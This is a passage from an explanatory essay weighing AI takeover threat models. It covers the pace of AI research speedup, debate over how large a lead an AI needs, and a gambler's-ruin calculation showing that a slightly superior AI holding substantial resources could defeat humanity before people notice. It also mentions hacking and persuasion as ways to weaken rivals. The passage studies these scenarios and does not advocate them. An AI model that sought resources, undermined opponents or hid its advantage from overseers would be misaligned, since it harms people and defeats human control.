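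The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the researchers analyse the tests. It falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. Kapoor and colleagues are more doubtful. They had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Both could be right, because AI might double the pace of research by doing the well-defined parts while people still choose the questions. Research would probably slow down again once choosing the questions became the slowest step.

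An AI with a large lead in ability would still need time to turn it into a physical advantage. Kokotajlo thinks defenders probably could not overcome a six-month lead, and would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of each other. But he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. Davidson replies that a six-month lead seems fine, since it would take years to build the factories and robots an AI needs for a takeover. In that case, the defenders' AI could learn everything the leading AI knew at the start of construction long before the factories were finished.

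The United States had a longer lead with nuclear weapons, testing its first bomb in July 1945, four years before the Soviet Union. It had few bombs for most of that time, and its monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948. American leaders weren't trying to conquer the world, so this doesn't show that they would have failed, only that being years ahead in one decisive technology doesn't automatically bring control over everyone else. Unlike a bomb, though, an AI could help design better versions of itself and so extend its lead.

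Davidson is probably right about attacks that need new factories. Kokotajlo's worry applies better to hacking and persuasion, because software can spread in hours and the leader might use it to weaken the follower before the follower catches up.

### An AI only slightly ahead

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* argues that an AI could be unbeatable by making only slightly better decisions than people, as long as it did so consistently in almost everything. The essay illustrates this with ratings in a team video game, where a player who gains 1,500 points raises their team's odds of winning from even to about three to one. The best players are about 12,000 points above average, which is eight such steps, so their odds in an average game would be 3⁸ to 1, or 6,561 to 1.

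The example shows how small steps add up, but a player eight steps above the average is more than slightly better. The essay's exact claim also requires the AI to outperform any combination of humans who oppose it. An AI could be slightly better than the best general, hacker and diplomat and still be worse than the thousands of people they would call on for help, especially if those people had AI tools.

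If an AI did have a slight advantage over everyone opposing it, would that be enough? A standard problem in probability, the gambler's ruin, gives a rough answer. Two sides share 200 units of resources and fight a long series of small contests. The loser of each contest hands one unit to the winner, and the match ends when one side has nothing left. If the AI wins each contest with probability *p* and starts with *a* units, its chance of ending up with everything is

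(1 − rᵃ) / (1 − r²⁰⁰), where r = (1 − p)/p

The formula doesn't work when *p* is exactly 50%, but in that case the AI's chance is simply its starting share.

| AI's chance of winning each contest | AI starts with 100 units | AI starts with 10 units | AI starts with 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 51% | 98% | 33% | 4% |
| 60% | Over 99.9% | 98% | 33% |

A tiny advantage is nearly decisive if the two sides start equal and keep playing. It helps an AI much less if the AI starts with almost nothing, because it would probably lose its few units to bad luck before the advantage made a difference. A larger advantage can make up for a poor start, as Leela's skill made up for a missing rook. So an AI only somewhat better than people could win, but mainly if people had already given it a substantial share of the world's resources.

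A real conflict wouldn't consist of equal, independent contests, and people could refuse to play. If both sides had equal resources and the AI had a 51% chance of winning each contest, the match would last about 4,800 contests on average. People would need about 10,000 results to be reasonably confident that the AI was winning by more than luck, so they might not stop in time. If the AI won 60% of the time, about a hundred results would be enough. An AI with a slight advantage would take longer to defeat humanity, but people would also find its advantage much harder to notice.
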